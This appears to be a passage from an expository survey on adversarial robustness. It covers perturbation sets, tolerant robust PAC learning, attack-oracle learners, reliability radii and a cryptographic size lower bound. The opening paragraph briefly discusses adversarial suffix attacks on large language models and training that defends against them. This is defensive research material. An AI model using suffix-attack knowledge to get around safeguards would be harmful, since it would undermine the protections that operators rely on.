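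Other work includes some real text in the search. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two results from 2025. MixAT combines embedding changes with some discrete attacks and takes about as long as training on embedding changes alone. Fu and co-workers found, in theory and in experiments, that training against short adversarial suffixes protects against much longer ones, and that the length covered grows as the square of the training length. If that holds, resisting suffixes 100 times as long requires training suffixes only 10 times as long.

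Similar methods are spreading to models that score text, such as those that rank search results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that work on ranking models has concentrated on synonym substitutions. It combines several training methods and tests whether the robustness carries over to attacks the training didn't target.

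## What if the set of possible corruptions is not known?

The results so far assume the set U(x) is given, but in practice someone has to choose it, often before seeing any attacks. Montasser and colleagues point out that people usually want robustness to "natural" or "imperceptible" changes. People use ℓp balls instead, partly because training requires an explicit set.

### A ball is a modelling choice

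A ball can leave out harmless changes and include harmful ones. If an image has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. This gives the largest possible ℓ∞ distance, 1, although a person sees the same stripes. Fog that blends every pixel with 40% white changes black pixels by 0.4, more than the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST. In text, substituting one character turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe", while the paraphrase "Patients can take it safely today" is at least 13 character edits away.

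A defence that is robust under one metric may not be robust under another. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack by Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen, who broke Mądry and colleagues' defence by switching to perturbations based on the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

Suppose, for example, that there are two equally likely inputs, each with one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The input with label 1 has a strong feature of 1 and weak features of 0.2 each, and the input with label 0 has the same values with minus signs. One classifier uses the sign of the strong feature, and another uses the sign of the sum of the weak features.

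| Classifier | ℓ∞ radius 0.5 | ℓ1 radius 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | robust, since 1 can fall only to 0.5 | fails, since 1 can fall to −4 |
| Sum of weak features | fails, since 20 can fall to −30 | robust, since 20 can fall only to 15 |

If the adversary may use either kind of perturbation, no classifier is robust. The adversary can move both inputs to the point with a strong feature of 0.5 and weak features of −0.2. An ℓ∞ perturbation reaches this point from the input with label 1, because no feature changes by more than 0.5. An ℓ1 perturbation reaches it from the input with label 0 by raising the strong feature by 1.5. Any label at this point is therefore wrong for one of the two inputs, so the adversarial risk is at least ½. However, the inputs are more than twice the radius apart in each metric, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for each perturbation set separately.

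### Tolerance for an uncertain radius

Even someone who has settled on a metric may not know the right radius. The usual guarantee still asks the learner to come within α of the best hypothesis at exactly ε. Ashtiani and colleagues consider this too precise for a target that is partly arbitrary. They introduce a tolerance γ and require only that

adversarial risk of the output at radius ε ≤ lowest adversarial risk in H at radius (1 + γ)ε + α

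Their bounds depend on the doubling dimension b of the metric space. If M is the smallest number such that M balls of half the radius can cover any ball, then b = log₂ M. In the ℓ∞ metric on d coordinates, a ball is a cube, which splits into 2^d cubes of half the width, so b = d.

Their first method, perturb-and-smooth, resembles what practitioners already do:

1. Replace each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)ε around it, and keep the label.
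2. Train an ordinary, non-robust learner on these points to get a classifier f.
3. Label each new input z by the majority of f's answers in the ball of radius γε around z.

If the adversary moves x to a point z where this majority is wrong, then f is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the larger ball around x and, in a d-dimensional normed space, fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^d of it. The adversary therefore succeeds only on inputs where f is wrong on at least a fraction ½(γ/(1 + γ))^d of the random points. If f's average error on random points is below α times this fraction, the adversarial risk is below α.

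The ordinary learner must therefore be extremely accurate. If some hypothesis has zero risk at the larger radius, the method needs a number of examples proportional to v(1 + 1/γ)^(cb)/α, for a constant c. With γ = ½ and 784 pixels, the factor (1 + 1/γ)^d is 3^784, or about 10^374.

Ashtiani and colleagues also show that the approach can fail without tolerance. Suppose all inputs with label 0 are at −1, all inputs with label 1 are at 1, and the adversary can move them by any distance below 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust, and a learner trained on random perturbations has no chance of finding it. If ε is 0.9 instead, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 works, and with γ = 0.1, about 80 examples of each class are enough to find one with 95% confidence. In the first case, tolerance only lowers the standard the learner has to meet, because at a radius of 1.1 even the best threshold has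 a risk of ½.

The second method replaces the single classifier f with an unweighted majority vote over many hypotheses. Each round reweights the points in the larger balls and adds a hypothesis that is right on at least two-thirds of the total weight. After T rounds, the vote's error is at most e^(−T/18). Reaching an error of 3^−784 takes about 15,500 rounds, after which smoothing removes the remaining errors. Up to logarithmic factors, the data required falls to v·b·log(1 + 1/γ)/α, with α² in place of α when no hypothesis is perfect.

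### One run of RERM, then smoothing

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) reached nearly the same bound with a much simpler learner. The learner runs RERM once at radius (1 + γ)ε and smooths the result over balls of radius γε.

The proof reduces the problem to a finite list of corruptions. For each input, imagine a list of points in the larger ball such that any hypothesis wrong on a share η of the ball is wrong at one of them. VC theory guarantees such a list with about v/η points. If the adversary can fool the smoothed classifier, the original hypothesis is wrong on a substantial share of the larger ball, and so at a listed point. RERM needs about v log k/α examples for lists of length k, which here gives

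v(log v + d log(1 + 1/γ))/α

up to further logarithmic factors. The list exists only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct it. For the case where no hypothesis is perfect, they use a fixed grid instead. RERM considers only the grid points in each larger ball, and the final classifier gives every input the label of its nearest grid point.

The output is "almost proper", a blurred version of a single member of H. Some departure from H is unavoidable, because there is a class with v = 1 on which every proper learner fails even with tolerance. Each hypothesis in that class makes errors at isolated points that come arbitrarily close to certain inputs, so shrinking the adversary's radius doesn't help. Smoothing helps because isolated points have no volume.

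The optimal bounds of 2026 hold without tolerance and do not depend on the dimension, so tolerance no longer has an advantage in the amount of data needed. It still allows a simpler learner, which runs RERM once instead of taking a vote over many runs or, in perturb-and-smooth, does not use RERM at all. Tolerance also suits a user who would accept any radius between ε and (1 + γ)ε, but the guarantee is weak if the lowest possible risk rises steeply between those radii.

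### Learning from an attacker

Tolerance handles uncertainty about a perturbation's size but not its kind. If a learner guards against small pixel changes, slightly enlarging the ℓ∞ ball gives no extra protection against rotations. Montasser and colleagues therefore studied learners that don't know U, the set of possible corruptions, at all but can consult an attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a corruption that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

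Their simplest method uses an online learner, which revises its classifier after each mistake:

1. Submit the current classifier to the oracle with each training example in turn.
2. Whenever the oracle finds a successful corruption, give it to the online learner with the correct label, and continue with the revised classifier.
3. Stop after a complete pass without a successful attack.

The number of revisions depends on the Littlestone dimension L, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force the best online learner to make when some hypothesis in H is always right. Each successful attack is such a mistake, so at most L attacks can succeed. The method needs m training examples, where m is proportional to (L + log(1/δ))/α, and about mL queries.

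L can be much larger than v. Thresholds have v = 1, but with a million possible positions L is about 20, because an opponent can keep choosing a point in the middle of the remaining candidates. On a continuous line the opponent can do this forever, so L is infinite. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with an attack oracle exactly when L is finite. For thresholds, the number of queries must grow in proportion to L even if the learner knows the data distribution, because it still has to find out which perturbation set the adversary uses.

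A more elaborate method reduces the data required to about v·v*²/α, which doesn't depend on L. But the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with v²v*², so the method isn't practical.

A learner can defend against rotations, fog and small pixel changes together by consulting a separate oracle for each, without redesigning the training method for every new set of corruptions. But there must still be a hypothesis that withstands all the attacks, and there was none in the example with two metrics.

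A perfect oracle is also hard to build. Its builder must specify U, and searching U is intractable for neural networks. With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee only a low error against future attacks by the same attacker, provided that it doesn't adapt. That error can be far below the adversarial risk.

If the attacker does adapt, the learner can keep learning after deployment. Suppose the operator of an online service discovers each successful attack afterwards, finds the correct label and updates the classifier. If some hypothesis withstands everything in U, at most L attacks will succeed in total, whatever U is and however the attacker changes tactics. This bound is useful for a spam filter, where a few early failures are tolerable, but less useful where a single failure is a disaster.

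### Predictions that come with a radius

Another option is to set the radius only when the classifier is in use. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proposes learners that return a label and a reliability radius r for each input z. The learner guarantees that the label is the true label of the original input if the adversary moved that input by less than r. It may also decline to give a guarantee.

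The guarantee assumes that some hypothesis in H labels every input correctly. The learner keeps all the hypotheses that fit the training data. The correct one is among them, so any label they all agree on is correct. The reliability radius is the distance from z to the nearest point where they disagree or where their common label changes.

For thresholds on a line, suppose the largest training input with label 0 is 3 and the smallest with label 1 is 5. The true threshold lies between 3 and 5.

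| Input received | Label | Reliability radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0, so the label is certain only if nobody moved the input |
| 4 | none guaranteed | none |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

No reliable learner can give a larger radius at any point. If a learner gave a radius of 3.5 at 8, the original input could have been 4.6, and the data do not determine the label of 4.6.

Certificates from randomised smoothing guarantee that a prediction stays the same throughout a ball, but not that it is correct, so a constant classifier would get a perfect certificate everywhere. Reliability radii also guarantee correctness, but only if the assumption about H holds.

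The radii can be useful for linear classifiers. Balcan and colleagues consider data with mean zero, uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and a log-concave density, such as standard normal data. If an ℓ2 adversary can move each input by up to ε, the proportion of inputs that keep a reliability radius of at least r after any such move is at least 1 − 2(ε + r), minus a term that vanishes as the training set grows. With ε = r = 0.1, this lower bound approaches 60%. For normal data, the proportion itself approaches 84%, the probability that an input is at least 0.2 from the true boundary.

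Computing the radius requires finding the nearest point where two hypotheses that fit the data disagree. This is a non-convex problem even for linear classifiers, and a solver that misses the nearest point will return a radius that is too large. Balcan and colleagues leave finding an efficient method for neural networks as an open problem. Another difficulty is that large networks can fit the same training set in so many ways that they may agree on very few new inputs.

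### When the adversary chooses the metric last

Not knowing the metric can also increase the memory a classifier needs. Döttling and colleagues constructed a task on which a small model is robust if the learner knows the metric, but every small model fails if the adversary chooses the metric after training.

In a simplified version, each input contains three encrypted copies of its label, and each copy has its own very long key. The learner can obtain all three keys during training. Under any given metric, the adversary can replace one copy but not the other two. If the learner knows which copies are safe, it can store the key to one of them. If it doesn't, and the model has room for only one key, the learner has to guess which to store. The adversary then chooses a metric that leaves that copy unprotected and replaces it with an encryption of the wrong label. A model with all three keys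 can decrypt every copy and recover the right label by majority vote.

The full version has n copies, of which the metric protects just over half. It gives each protected copy a weight of 1 and each other copy a weight of 1/n, and the total weight of the altered copies must stay below 1. With n = 10,000 and keys of 10^10 bits, the sizes are:

| Situation | Size of model |
|---|---|
| Metric known, one key is enough | about 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes |
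| Metric unknown, all keys are enough | 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes |
| Metric unknown, every efficient classifier fails | up to 5 × 10^13 bits, or 6.25 terabytes |

The adversary finds out which keys the model contains by replacing one copy at a time with an encryption of the opposite label and checking whether the classifier's accuracy changes. The keys are random, so they can't be compressed, and the encryption scheme makes an incomplete key useless. A model too small to hold half the keys can therefore depend only on fewer than half the copies, and the adversary can choose a metric that leaves all of those copies unprotected.

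The theorem of Döttling and colleagues rules out robust models only up to half the size of the full set of keys. The learner recovers these keys from small pieces attached to the training examples. The examples otherwise consist mostly of encrypted labels, so the raw training set is much larger than the keys. The theorem is therefore narrower than their conclusion that a robust model must essentially contain its entire training data.

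The result assumes that standard cryptographic problems are hard, that the classifier runs in polynomial time, and that the adversary can query the trained model before choosing the metric. The limit on size is also essential, because without it a learner could store the whole training set and train a new model once it knew the metric. The task is built around encryption, so the theorem rules out a compact method that works for every task but doesn't show that image recognition has the same problem.
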